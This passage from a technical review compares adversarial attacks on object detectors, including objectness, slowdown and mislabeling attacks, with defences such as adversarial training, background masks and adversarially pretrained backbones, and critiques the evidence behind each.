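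They also argue that an objectness attack harms all three tasks at once. In a t-SNE plot for one KITTI image, the classification-loss and box-loss attacks formed separate groups, and the objectness attacks partly overlapped both. This plot, like Zhang and Wang's, is weak evidence.

### Training on objectness attacks

Choi and Tian then trained YOLOv4 on six kinds of attack, using FGSM with a budget of 4. For one of the six, "worst of three", they extended the worse-of-two rule to include objectness. For this version, each training step uses both the clean image and the attacked one. The scores below are for a ten-step PGD attack on objectness, also with a budget of 4. Scores under a whole-loss attack differ by at most 1.2 points.

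| Training attack | KITTI | COCO_traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Box-loss | 37.9 | 33.2 |
| Classification-loss | 39.3 | 31.7 |
| Worse of two | 36.1 | 33.3 |
| Whole-loss | 39.7 | 34.6 |
| Objectness | 49.4 | 33.3 |
| Worst of three | 42.3 | 34.8 |

On KITTI, objectness training scores almost 10 points higher than whole-loss training. On COCO_traffic it scores 1.3 points lower, even though the test attacks objectness, and all six trained detectors are within about 3 points of one another. Choi and Tian suggest that the classification and box gradients conflict more on KITTI, so training works better there when it ignores them. That could be right, but they did not measure the conflict across either dataset.

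The worst-of-three result on KITTI is hard to reconcile with the other results. If objectness attacks do the most damage, the rule should usually choose them, and the detector should perform much like the one trained on objectness alone, but it scores 7 points lower. The rule may often have chosen one of the other images, or results may vary this much between training runs. One score per method isn't enough to tell which.

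About half of the gain on KITTI does not depend on training with objectness attacks. That training raised the score under the objectness attack by 21 points, but training with classification-loss attacks also raised it by 11, even though those attacks lower the undefended detector's score by only 3 points at this budget.

Choi and Tian give no clean scores for the trained detectors, so the price of this robustness is unknown.

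### Using objectness to count false boxes

*Overload* (2023) presents a simpler slowdown attack than Phantom Sponges. It raises the confidence of every candidate, regardless of where the boxes are. Wang, Wang and colleagues train against such attacks by using the detector's own objectness loss instead of running the attacks during training.

An attack can raise a background candidate's objectness score by raising its loss, because the correct objectness is 0. For example, if 10,000 background candidates each have an objectness of 0.01, their total loss is about 100. With a threshold of 0.25 and class scores ignored, none of them reaches NMS. If an attack raises them all to 0.3, the total loss rises to about 3,570 and all 10,000 reach NMS.

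However, the match is only approximate. An attack that raised 2,000 of the candidates to 0.825 and left the rest unchanged would produce the same loss with a fifth as many boxes. Since the time NMS takes can grow with the square of the number of boxes, the two attacks would slow the detector by very different amounts.

On VOC images, Wang, Wang and colleagues compared the detector's outputs under *Overload*'s attack with its outputs under attacks on the standard losses, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was between 0.875 and 0.95 for the objectness attack, but only between 0 and 0.2 for the classification-loss attack. For a detector that scores objectness and class separately, attacking objectness therefore approximates *Overload*'s attack much better than attacking the classification loss does.

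### Background attention

Slowdown attacks create false boxes on background before they create them on real objects, and the boxes on background need smaller changes. In a few example images, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that false cars were easier to produce than false boats on a racetrack, while false boats were easier on a beach. Background seems most vulnerable to false detections of objects that would plausibly appear there.

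The training attack therefore concentrates on the background. A mask sets the perturbation to zero over each object, while pixel values elsewhere can change by up to 1 on the 0–255 scale. PGD runs for four steps to increase the objectness loss, and the detector is then trained on the perturbed image using its full loss. A larger mask leaves more of each object unchanged, which preserves accuracy on clean images, but the trained detector then produces more false boxes.

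The size of the mask depends on the hardware. Let $C$ be the number of boxes that reach NMS, $D$ the time left for NMS after the network has run, and $a$ and $b$ constants measured on the device. The detector is fast enough if

$$aC^2 + bC < D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C < \frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 4aD}}{2a}$$

The squared term accounts for comparing boxes, and the other term accounts for moving data between the graphics processor and the main processor. The published solution has a minus sign under the root and omits the $-b$, so it would give a lower limit when more time is available. Training starts with masks as large as the objects. The masks are then meant to shrink step by step, with training restarting from the pretrained weights each time, until the number of boxes under attack is within the device's limit.

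The next table gives AP50 on VOC for two detectors. The "objectness" column is Wang, Wang and colleagues' version of Choi and Tian's defence.

| Detector and test | No defence | Worse of two | Objectness | Objectness with background attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, clean | 73.3 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 68.9 |
| YOLOv5s, Daedalus | 12.8 | 50.1 | 48.4 | 50.3 |
| YOLOv5s, Phantom Sponges | 7.5 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 61.3 |
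| YOLOv5s, *Overload* | 4.5 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 53.3 |
| YOLOv8s, clean | 82.5 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 72.6 |
| YOLOv8s, Daedalus | 18.8 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 69.7 |
| YOLOv8s, Phantom Sponges | 6.8 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 66.1 |
| YOLOv8s, *Overload* | 7.7 | 53.0 | 62.4 | 66.5 |

Background attention scores best of the three defences in every row, but attacking objectness seems to contribute little to this result. On YOLOv5s, objectness training without the mask does slightly worse than worse-of-two training in all four tests, even though all three attacks raise box scores and worse-of-two training never attacks objectness. Objectness training helps only on YOLOv8s, by 9 points under *Overload* and 3 under Phantom Sponges.

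The mask mostly improves clean accuracy. With it, YOLOv5s scores 13 points higher on clean images and 2 to 8 points higher under attack. The masked detector loses a larger share of its clean score under attack than the other two do. A mask also weakens the training attack, and training on weaker attacks generally reduces clean accuracy less, so the mask might have helped worse-of-two training just as much. Wang, Wang and colleagues did not try that combination.

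On BDD, a set of driving scenes with many small objects, the advantage of background attention nearly disappears. YOLOv5s's score on clean images falls from 50.7 to 34.6 with background attention and to 34.0 with worse-of-two training. Masks over small objects leave almost the whole image open to attack, so they offer little protection.

The defence has a much clearer effect on speed. On a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and similar devices, it raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. With software optimized for the hardware, an undefended YOLOv5s on the same device took 19 milliseconds per image normally and 88 under *Overload*. The defended version took 20 under attack. On the slower Jetson Xavier NX, the attack raised the time per image from 31 to 419 milliseconds, and the defence brought it back to 31.

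YOLOv8s had less to gain, since *Overload* slowed it only from 18 to 22 milliseconds on the Orin. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, YOLOv8 passes at most 8,000 candidates to NMS, compared with 25,000 for YOLOv5. *Latency NMS Attacks* concludes that such attacks have little practical effect, because they did not cause the claimed slowdowns in realistic settings or transfer to other models. According to the survey, however, attacks on YOLOv5 can still make NMS take two seconds when it runs on a CPU instead of a GPU.

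JPEG compression is another defence, and it requires no retraining. The survey reports that it returned the number of boxes to normal for three of four slowdown attacks on a small YOLOv8. Neither compression nor background attention has been tested against a slowdown attack designed to get around it.

### Detectors without an objectness score

The argument for attacking the objectness score is based on a design that newer detectors have largely abandoned. *TACO* (2024), a paper on camouflage for hiding trucks from detectors, notes that the developers of the Ultralytics YOLO models removed the score because they found it redundant. Even their updated versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 lack it.

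In detectors without a separate objectness score, another part of the output determines whether a box is kept. In SSD, RetinaNet and DETR, it is the background or "no object" class. In YOLOv8 and its successors, a box is kept if its highest class score passes the threshold. Cascade R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN, checks objectness once and a background class three times, so Li and Shafto attack one objectness loss and three classification losses to make an object vanish.

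The best target for an attack therefore depends on the detector. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) compared patches that hide products from a shop's cameras. Patches trained to lower objectness worked well on YOLOv5, but targeting the class score worked better on Faster R-CNN.

If a detector has no objectness score, hiding an object means lowering every class score on it, and any score left out of the attack can produce a new detection. When *TACO*'s attack excluded boxes that had a low IoU with the truck, the detector reported apples and suitcases on the truck's surface. Creating a false box is easier because one high class score is enough.

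In these detectors, the classification loss does the work of the objectness loss as well as its own. Advice to attack objectness rather than classification therefore has no direct meaning for them. The underlying idea still applies, because an attacker can use the highest class score and ignore which class it belongs to. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, do this with YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, a fast relative of DETR. With $c_i$ as the confidence of candidate $i$ and $\sigma$ as a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, their attack on the two YOLO models raises

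$$\sum_i \sigma\left(50\,(c_i - 0.25)\right)$$

Each candidate adds almost 0 when it is well below the threshold and almost 1 when it is well above, so the sum is close to the number of surviving boxes. In the earlier example, the sum would be about 9,240 for the 10,000 weak boxes and 2,000 for the 2,000 strong ones, while the objectness loss was the same for both. A second term in the attack spreads the boxes across the image.

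These detectors run without NMS, and the false boxes changed their running time by no more than 1%. The delay occurred in the tracker instead, which follows each object across video frames and has to match every new box to an existing track. With a budget of 8, one fixed perturbation per detector made the whole system 1.09 to 1.47 times slower with a common tracker, and no frame missed its 33-millisecond deadline. With a budget of 32, the worst combination was 13.5 times slower and missed every deadline.

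Gu and colleagues defend the tracker by capping the number of boxes it accepts. The cap that restored normal speed with RT-DETR let through only 42% of the detections on clean images. Training the detector to produce fewer false boxes would therefore be better if it worked, but they did not test adversarial training.

### Mislabeling and stronger attacks

Neither defence has been tested against a mislabeling attack. Choi and Tian tested their trained detectors only against attacks on objectness and on the whole loss. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested theirs only against Daedalus, Phantom Sponges and *Overload*, all of which add false boxes. This is a serious gap because a mislabeling attack such as TOG's can leave objectness unchanged.

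Objectness training might still give some protection, since it teaches the detector to label attacked images correctly. Background attention should give less, because its masks keep most of the perturbation off the objects, and the detector rarely has to recognize an object whose own pixels have changed. This could also leave the detector open to vanishing attacks.

Choi and Tian test with ten attack steps of 1 intensity level each, which is reasonable for a budget of 4 levels, but they do not say whether they regenerated the attacks for each trained detector. If they reused attacks made for the undefended YOLOv4, the scores overstate how much adversarial training improved robustness.

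Wang, Wang and colleagues' tests allow much larger perturbations, but they use slowdown attacks, which are inefficient at lowering accuracy. The tests limit the $\ell_2$ norm of the perturbation to 70, which for a 640 by 640 image with values from 0 to 1 is an average change of about 16 levels, compared with a training budget of 1. At a norm of 20, or about 5 levels, *Overload* reduced the accuracy of the undefended YOLOv5s only from 73.3 to 66.1, whereas Choi and Tian's PGD attack on objectness lowered YOLOv4's by 52 points with a budget of 4. A detector that keeps its accuracy under *Overload* could therefore still lose most of it to ordinary PGD.

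## The case for attacking the whole loss and changing the pretraining instead

Li and colleagues argue that it matters little which loss is attacked. In a paper first posted in 2023 and revised for a journal in 2025, they retested earlier defences with a more careful attack and found that worse-of-two training, class-weighted training and plain whole-loss training gave almost the same robustness.

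The backbone's pretraining made a much larger difference. Engineers usually build a detector by attaching its other parts to a backbone that has already learned to classify photographs. If the backbone learned from attacked photographs, the finished detector is much harder to fool. Li and colleagues therefore recommend starting with an adversarially pretrained backbone and training the detector with the simplest attack, which targets the whole loss.

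### The retest

Earlier tests of these defences used PGD with steps as large as the whole budget. With a budget of 8, a pixel value that starts at its original level can then only stay there or move 8 levels up or down. Suppose the loss is highest when the value is 3 levels up. The attack jumps to 8, where the gradient points back, so it returns to 0 and repeats. With steps of 2 levels, it would end up moving between 2 and 4, close to the peak.

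Li and colleagues attacked the classification loss, the box-regression loss and the class-weighted sum that Chen, Kung and Chen had proposed. Each attack ran for 20 steps with a budget ε of 8 levels and a step size of ε/4, or 2 levels. The table gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN on VOC. The first three detectors started from an ordinary backbone.

| Training attack | Clean images | Classification-loss attack | Box-loss attack | Class-weighted attack |
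|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse of two | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| Class-weighted | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| Whole-loss | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
| Whole-loss, with an adversarially pretrained backbone | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |

Under each attack, the first three detectors are within 1.1 points of one another. Two training runs of the same method could easily differ by that much, and none of the three leads in every column. The pretrained backbone adds 11 to 13 points in every column.

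Part of that gain comes from a better detector, since the clean score rises too. But the detector also keeps a larger share of its clean score under attack. That share rises from 32% with the ordinary backbone to 46% with the robust one under the classification-loss attack, and from 69% to 74% under the box-loss attack.

The classification-loss attack does the most damage in every row. This is slightly surprising because Chen, Kung and Chen found their class-weighted attack stronger on SSD. It reduced their version of the worse-of-two detector to 18.2, compared with 22.1 under the classification-loss attack. On Faster R-CNN, balancing the classes and adding the box loss seems to have made the attack a little weaker.

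In Zhang and Wang's original comparison, worse-of-two training beat whole-loss training by almost 11 points under the classification-loss attack, but here it trails by 0.8. The finer attack may explain the change, but the two experiments also differ in other ways. Zhang and Wang trained SSD from scratch, while these detectors are two-stage models that started from a pretrained backbone. Faster R-CNN's whole loss also includes proposal-stage terms that SSD's lacks.

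### How a smaller step broke RobustDet

The step size mattered most for RobustDet, the defence that Dong and colleagues built after finding that clean and attacked images require conflicting changes to the same weights. RobustDet is an SSD with several sets of filters. A small extra network, the adversarial image discriminator, looks at the image first and outputs one weight $\pi_i$ for each set, with the weights adding up to 1. The detector then uses the blend

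$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\, \theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th set of filters. With two sets and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the filters would be nine tenths of the first set plus one tenth of the second. If clean and attacked images receive different weights, the detector can process them differently, and what it learns from one kind no longer has to overwrite what it learned from the other.

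Because an attacker can also try to mislead the discriminator, Dong and colleagues trained it with a loss that compares three images at a time. This loss pulls the weights for two clean images (or two attacked ones) together and pushes the weights for a clean and an attacked image apart. A second version of RobustDet also reconstructs the clean image from its internal features, so that an attacked image and its original produce similar features. Their released code trains the detector on worse-of-two attacks.

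RobustDet's reported results were far better than any before them. It scored 75.4 on clean VOC images, only 2.1 points below an ordinary SSD, whereas other adversarially trained SSDs had lost 25 points or more. It scored 41.5 under the classification-loss attack and 45.2 under the box-loss attack. The version with reconstruction scored 45.9 and 49.1 under the same attacks.

Li and colleagues then repeated the classification-loss attack and changed only the step size, from ε to ε/4. RobustDet's score fell from 41.5 to 0.7, below the 1.3 that an SSD with no defence had scored in their tests.

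The immediate cause is that steps of 8 levels overshoot. Steps this large still work on an ordinary SSD. Dong and colleagues used them to reduce one to 1.8, so the coarse attack looked strong enough. In RobustDet, however, every change to the image also changes the filters that process it, so the loss can rise and fall over short distances, and an attack needs small steps to follow it.

The discriminator is probably the weak point. If an attack makes the image look clean to the discriminator, the detector will use filters suited to clean images, and there is little reason to expect those to be more robust than an ordinary SSD's. A score of 0.7 fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. When Dong and colleagues removed the discriminator's special loss, the score under the coarse attack fell from 41.5 to 37.3, which also supports this explanation.

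They had also tested RobustDet with one to 20 steps, without varying the step size, and took its steady performance as a sign that it would generalize to other attacks.

RobustDet's failure probably comes from the parts that Dong and colleagues added to the detector rather than from worse-of-two training itself, since the Faster R-CNN trained by that rule kept a score of 18.2 under the finer attack.

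### Adversarial pretraining

A backbone usually trains first on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs with one label each. In adversarial pretraining, the backbone learns to classify these photographs while PGD attacks them, just as Mądry and colleagues trained their classifiers. This task has no boxes and only one loss, so there is no need to choose which loss to attack. An engineer then removes the final classification layer, attaches the detector's heads and trains the whole detector on attacked images as usual.

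Changing the pretraining may help so much for two reasons. First, both heads work from the backbone's features, so an attack on either loss has to act through the backbone. Second, adversarial training generally needs more images than ordinary training, and ImageNet has nearly 80 times as many as the usual VOC training set.

The second reason also makes the retest harder to interpret. The detector with the robust backbone had far more adversarial training than the other three, so its gain may come from the amount of training rather than from anything special about the backbone. The difference matters little to an engineer who can download a finished robust backbone, but it matters more for a theory of which attack to train on. The extra training used attacks on a classification loss alone, yet the detector gained 11.5 points under the box-loss attack.

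*COCO-O* (2023) reports a parallel result for non-adversarial changes, using a benchmark of unusual images such as sketches and paintings. It found that the backbone matters more for robustness to such changes than the head or the "neck", the layers between the two that combine features. It also found no benefit from the end-to-end transformer design that DETR introduced.

### The training recipe

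Li and colleagues combine an adversarially pretrained backbone, a fast form of adversarial training called FreeAT, and a lower learning rate for the backbone than for the rest of the detector. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update.

FreeAT, short for free adversarial training, saves computation by using each gradient calculation twice. Ordinary PGD training runs several backward passes to build the attack and uses only the gradients for the pixels. A backward pass can also supply the gradients for the weights at little extra cost. FreeAT takes a batch of images and works as follows:

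1. Add the current perturbation to the images and compute the loss.
2. Run one backward pass, which gives the gradients for both the weights and the pixels.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss, and the perturbation to raise it.
4. Repeat on the same batch, keeping the new perturbation, until the batch has been through $m$ rounds.

With $m = 4$, FreeAT goes through the training set a quarter as many times as ordinary training, so it needs the same total number of backward passes. Ten-step PGD needs eleven times as many. Chen, Kung and Chen had already used FreeAT with $m = 4$ for object detection.

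Whole-loss attacks suit FreeAT particularly well. The attack raises the same loss that training lowers, so one backward pass computes the gradients for both. Class-weighted training takes its pixel gradients from one loss and its weight gradients from another, which requires a second pass. Worse-of-two training needs separate pixel gradients for the classification loss and the box-regression loss. If the three methods produce equally robust detectors, needing less computation is a good reason to attack the whole loss.

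When Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) followed this recipe on COCO in *PBCAT*, they used a ResNet-50 backbone (a common 50-layer network) that Salman and colleagues had trained adversarially on ImageNet. They trained the detectors for 48 epochs with a learning rate of 0.0001, cut to a tenth after the 40th. Training took 34 hours for Faster R-CNN, 26 for FCOS (a one-stage detector without anchors) and 32 for DN-DETR (a descendant of DETR).

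The lower learning rate for the backbone makes sense because a robust backbone can lose its robustness during further training. In *FROD*, Awais, Lyu and colleagues (2023) show how quickly this happens. They fitted RetinaNet with an adversarially pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it on ordinary VOC images. They varied how many of the backbone's four blocks could change and whether its batch normalization updated its statistics. The attack below is ten-step PGD on the classification loss with a budget of 8.

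| Backbone and training | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backbone, ordinary training | 64.8 | 0.01 |
| Robust backbone, three blocks retrained, old statistics | 59.6 | 0.4 |
| Robust backbone, few or no blocks retrained, old statistics | 64.1 | 10.2 |
| The same, with updated statistics | 67.1 | 20.3 |
| Robust backbone, with adversarial training added near the end | 64.8 | 25.2 |

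Swapping in the robust backbone alone achieves almost nothing, because ordinary training then overwrites what made it robust. Retraining fewer blocks preserves more of the robustness, and updating the normalization doubles the score under attack. A low learning rate is a milder form of the same precaution, because the backbone still adapts to detection, but slowly. Li and colleagues' recipe also differs in training on attacked images throughout, which continues to favor robustness in the backbone.

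The fourth row is striking because that detector never trained on attacked detection images. It scores 20.3, close to the 19.0 of Li and colleagues' Faster R-CNN, which had an ordinary backbone and full adversarial training, and its clean score is almost 9 points higher. The comparison is rough because the detectors differ, the attack on RetinaNet used half as many steps, and Awais and colleagues give no step size, a serious omission in light of RobustDet. But pretraining alone may provide about as much robustness as adversarial training of the detector alone.

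For the last row, Awais and colleagues trained on clean images for 30 epochs and on one-step attacks for the remaining 20. They added an imitation loss, which penalizes the backbone when its features move away from those of a frozen copy of the original. They measured the training time at 1.9 times that of ordinary training, compared with 13.5 times for class-weighted training.

Awais and colleagues also present their scores as an improvement on worse-of-two and class-weighted training. However, the VOC scores they list for those methods are identical to those Chen, Kung and Chen published for an SSD with a VGG backbone. The table therefore compares different detectors as well as different defences, so it can't show how much of the improvement comes from pretraining.

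The recipe is also hard to apply to YOLO, one of the most popular families of detectors. YOLO models use custom backbones, and *PBCAT* notes that nobody had released adversarially pretrained versions of them. Making a YOLO detector robust this way would first require running the ImageNet stage, a much larger job than the 34 hours of detector training.

### How AP50 understates damage to boxes

In the retest on VOC, the box-loss attack looks much weaker than the classification-loss attack, but those scores are all AP50. Li and colleagues' results on COCO include AP75 as well:

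| Faster R-CNN on COCO | AP50 | AP75 | AP75 as a share of AP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.3 | 31.6 | 64% |
| Classification-loss attack | 25.5 | 15.1 | 59% |
| Box-loss attack | 40.5 | 17.0 | 42% |

The box-loss attack lowers the detector's AP50 by 8.8 points, and the classification-loss attack lowers it by 23.8. AP75 falls by 14.6 and 16.5 points, respectively, so the two attacks are almost equally harmful by that metric.

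A box 100 pixels wide fails AP75 once it shifts sideways by more than about 14 pixels, but passes AP50 until it has shifted 33. Many boxes under the box-loss attack must have fallen between the two thresholds, either shifted or wrongly sized. An undefended Faster R-CNN scored only 0.2 on VOC under this kind of attack, even by AP50. Adversarial training therefore seems to turn a complete failure into less accurate boxes, which barely lowers AP50.

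Awais and colleagues' results for RetinaNet on COCO follow the same pattern, with AP averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in place of AP75. Their adversarially trained detector scored 15.3 in AP50 under the classification-loss attack and 25.3 under the box-loss attack, a gap of 10 points. On the averaged measure, which is stricter, it scored 8.8 and 11.0, a gap of about 2 points.

How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. A shop that counts customers can tolerate boxes that are 20 pixels off, but a car that estimates its distance to a pedestrian from the bottom edge of a box may not be able to. It also affects comparisons of training methods, because most of the VOC results researchers have used to choose a loss, including those in the retest, are AP50 scores. If training on box-loss attacks kept boxes tighter, AP50 would miss much of the benefit.

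### The errors that remain

The COCO results also suggest which errors remain after training. Under the classification-loss attack, AP75 falls only slightly faster than AP50, so the remaining correct detections are almost as well placed as before. Most of the drop in AP must come from objects that the detector misses or mislabels and from false boxes that outrank real ones. Average precision can't separate these errors. Under the box-loss attack, poorly placed boxes account for much more of the drop.

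Dong and colleagues saw a similar split in a worse-of-two SSD, whose labels changed more than its boxes moved. Wrong labels would also help explain why some classes remain so fragile. Chen, Kung and Chen list the average precision of each VOC class for their class-weighted SSD under a ten-step version of the worse-of-two attack:

| Class | Average precision under attack |
|---|---|
| Car | 41.1 |
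| Aeroplane | 35.4 |
| Horse | 33.6 |
| Person | 31.4 |
| Sheep | 17.3 |
| Cat | 14.6 |
| Dog | 11.6 |
| Bottle | 10.1 |
| Potted plant | 9.6 |
| Cow | 8.9 |

Bottles and potted plants are hard for SSD even without an attack, because they are often small or partly hidden. But an ordinary SSD detects cats and dogs on clean photographs about as well as it detects cars, so accuracy on them has fallen much further than on bottles and plants. One explanation is that VOC has several four-legged animals that look alike, which gives an attack a nearby wrong label for each of them. Horses don't fit this explanation neatly, and counting which labels replaced which would test it better.

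False detections also become less common. In Awais and colleagues' example images, PGD made an ordinary detector report objects that weren't there, and their defence removed most of these. The perturbations used against the ordinary detector were barely visible, while those used against the robust one contained patterns resembling televisions and people. Apparently, the attack could fool the robust detector only by adding patterns that looked a little like real objects.

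### Does the choice of loss still matter?

A defender of worse-of-two training could object that the retest may not have used the original method, because Li and colleagues write the rule as a maximum for each object instead of a choice between two whole images. Each image may be worse for some of the objects, so following the formula literally would require a different attack, such as one that raises whichever loss is larger on each object.

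The difference could affect the result. The larger gradient usually dominates a sum of losses, so such an attack might behave much like one on the whole loss, and a tie between the two methods would not be surprising. But the formula may just be loose notation for the original rule.

The released code doesn't settle this. Li and colleagues' repository lists six trained models, all for COCO and all trained with FreeAT. It has no configuration for worse-of-two or class-weighted training. Li and colleagues also had no official code to copy, because the inventors of both methods released none, as Dong and colleagues note in their repository. When Chen, Kung and Chen reimplemented worse-of-two training, they had to guess the number of attack steps.

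A larger gap is that Li and colleagues trained no detector on the classification loss alone or on the box-regression loss alone. All three attacks in their comparison use both losses in some way, so the close scores say little about what happens when training leaves one out. Awais and colleagues did run that comparison, starting from a robust backbone and changing the loss that the attack raises in the final 20 epochs:

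| Loss attacked in training | Clean images | Classification-loss attack |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 64.8 | 25.2 |
| Box regression | 66.1 | 21.6 |
| Both | 65.3 | 21.2 |

Here the choice of loss makes a difference of 4 points, even with a robust backbone and a short period of adversarial training. But the test attack raises the classification loss, which favours the detector trained against that attack. Awais and colleagues give no matching scores under the box-loss attack. They suggest that classification-loss attacks work best because the backbone had already trained on similar attacks. If so, the best loss to attack depends on the pretraining.

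The caps that Chen, Kung and Chen placed on the two losses in their whole-loss attack also affected the results on SSD. As they varied the caps, the clean score ranged from 34.3 to 53.5, the score under the ten-step classification-loss attack from 17.3 to 22.6, and the score under the box-loss attack from 29.2 to 33.7. Capping the classification loss at 2 and the box-regression loss at 6 gave the best score against the classification-loss attack.

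These differences are large compared with those in the retest, but some look like chance. A very high cap should have almost the same effect as no cap, yet the clean score fell from 43.0 to 34.3 as the cap on both losses rose from 6 to 8, and was 46.9 with no cap. With swings that large and only one training run per setting, gaps of a few points are hard to trust. The gain of 11 to 13 points from adversarial pretraining is easier to believe because it appears on clean images and under all three attacks.

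## The case for mixing attacks that cause different errors

Most of the defences described so far train a detector on one family of attacks. Lébé and colleagues point out that such training usually depends on a single attack objective, budget and loss, so the robustness may not carry over to other attacks. In a benchmark from February 2026, Winter and colleagues argue for training sets that combine attacks that cause different errors, such as wrong labels in some images and missing or false boxes in others.

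The best mix combined two attacks, and the detector trained on it resisted each attack almost as well as a detector trained on that attack alone. Why the mix worked is less certain, because the two attacks differ in strength as well as in the errors they cause, and the tests probably used attacked images made for undefended detectors.

### Finding objects and naming them

Because mAP requires both a well-placed box and the right label, Winter and colleagues add two measures that try to separate localization from classification. Both measures use an IoU threshold of 0.5.

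Their first measure is average precision (AP) with all classes merged into one, so a box around a dog counts as correct even if its label is "sheep". This merged AP falls when the detector misses objects, misplaces boxes or gives false boxes high scores.

The other measure is the classification success ratio (CSR). For each real object, it takes the highest-scoring box that overlaps the object enough and checks the label. With $TP_c$ as the number of objects of class $c$ that pass this check and $N_{GT}$ as the number of real objects,

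$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\sum_c TP_c}{N_{GT}}$$

CSR depends partly on how many objects the detector finds, because missed objects still count in $N_{GT}$, although Winter and colleagues want it to measure naming independently of finding. Suppose one attack hides four of ten dogs, and another makes the detector label four of them as sheep. CSR is 60% in both cases, but merged AP is about 60% for the first attack and 100% for the second. A high merged AP with a low CSR is therefore a clear sign of mislabeling. When both are low, CSR isn't enough to determine how many objects the detector found but misnamed.

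### The four attacks

OSFD, short for object-aware significant feature distortion, doesn't use any of the detector's losses. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, attack the features that the backbone passes to the rest of the detector. Let $F_{ij}(x)$ be feature value $j$ in stage $i$ of the backbone, $N_i$ the number of values in that stage, and $T$ a small random rotation or resizing followed by a blur. The attack raises

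$$\sum_i \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_j \left( F_{ij}(T(x')) - k\,F_{ij}(x) \right)^2$$

with $k = 3$. This pushes each feature of the attacked image $x'$ away from three times its value in the clean image. Say a feature at the centre of a dog has a value of 2 in the clean image. The attacked version starts near 2, and the way to get further from 6 is down, so the dog's features weaken. Just beside the dog, the clean value might be 0.1. If the random rotation moves part of the dog there, the attacked value could be 1, and the way to get further from 0.3 is up. The attack therefore weakens features on objects and strengthens those around them, which hides the objects and produces false boxes nearby.

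EBAD changes the label of one randomly chosen object to a class that does not appear in the image. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) introduced it in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*. Like TOG's mislabeling attack, it lowers the training loss for a false answer, but it does so for several detectors at once. Their losses differ greatly in scale, with YOLOv3's nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's. Simply adding them would produce an attack mostly on YOLOv3, so EBAD weights the loss $L_i$ of each of the $N$ detectors by

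$$\alpha_i = \frac{\sum_j L_j}{N L_i}$$

If the losses are 60 and 1, their weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, which makes both weighted losses equal 30.5. With a budget of 10, this balancing raised the success rate on Faster R-CNN from 27.9% to 71.1% but lowered it on YOLOv3 from 91.5% to 85.7%. After balancing the losses, the attack tries the image on the target detector and adjusts the weights according to the result. Zhang and Wang objected to adding the classification and box-regression losses because of a similar imbalance.

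CAA also changes a chosen object's label, but makes the rest of the scene fit the new one. In an example from *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021), the attack tries to make the detector report a bird as a table. Tables often appear with chairs, so it also tries to turn a second bird into a chair and, if necessary, add a chair that isn't there. It adds these changes one at a time until the detector makes the intended mistake or the attempts run out.

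The fourth attack is Phantom Sponges, by Shapira and colleagues, which uses one perturbation for all images to add false objects.

### What each attack damages

Winter and colleagues ran the attacks on detectors that had trained on COCO, and tested them on VOC 2007. These are the scores for YOLOv3, with EBAD and OSFD made on the same detector:

| Attack | mAP | Merged AP | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
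| None | 75.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 19.3 | 64.1 | 42.0 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 6.0 | 38.1 | 27.6 |
| OSFD | 6.6 | 5.2 | 25.6 |
| Phantom Sponges | 63.7 | 71.6 | 76.0 |

EBAD mostly damages classification, halving CSR but lowering merged AP by only a fifth. CAA harms both classification and localization, partly because it can add false objects.

OSFD reduces merged AP to about 5, and false boxes must be a large part of the reason. A CSR of 25.6 means that the detector still placed a correctly labeled box on about a quarter of the objects. If those boxes had outranked the false ones, merged AP would have been about 25.

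Phantom Sponges lowers both measures by only about a tenth, probably because most of its false boxes score lower than the real ones.

A larger budget barely helps EBAD against an undefended YOLOv3. As ε rises from 10 to 50, mAP falls from 22.0 to 18.1, and CSR stays at about 42. This would make sense if EBAD changes only one object per image, as in its original design.

### Transfer between detectors

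Winter and colleagues left out TOG and AFOG because they wanted attacks that work on detectors other than the one used to make them. TOG's untargeted attack reduced the score of its own YOLOv3 from 78.72 to 1.88, but a different implementation of YOLOv3 still scored 59.47. Under TOG's vanishing attack, the first implementation scored 17.22 and the second 66.87.

Chow and colleagues had also found that attacks work best on the detector used to make them. But Ding and colleagues' results suggest that using YOLOv3 made TOG look worse. After they gave TOG two standard additions that improve transfer, the other seven detectors in their test averaged 37.3 mAP on TOG images made on YOLOv3 and 13.0 on those made on Faster R-CNN. The corresponding averages for OSFD were 11.8 and 3.9.

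AFOG, the attack by Yahn and colleagues on transformer detectors, failed for a different reason. With pixel changes of up to 30 levels, it reduced DETR's mAP to 13.23. When Winter and colleagues resized the attacked images back to their original dimensions, DETR's mAP was 66.56. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which probably destroys the attack's finely tuned pattern.

This is a good reason to leave AFOG out of a stored training set, because images are usually resized before they reach a detector. Poor transfer between detectors matters less for a defence, because the attacks can be generated against the detector being trained.

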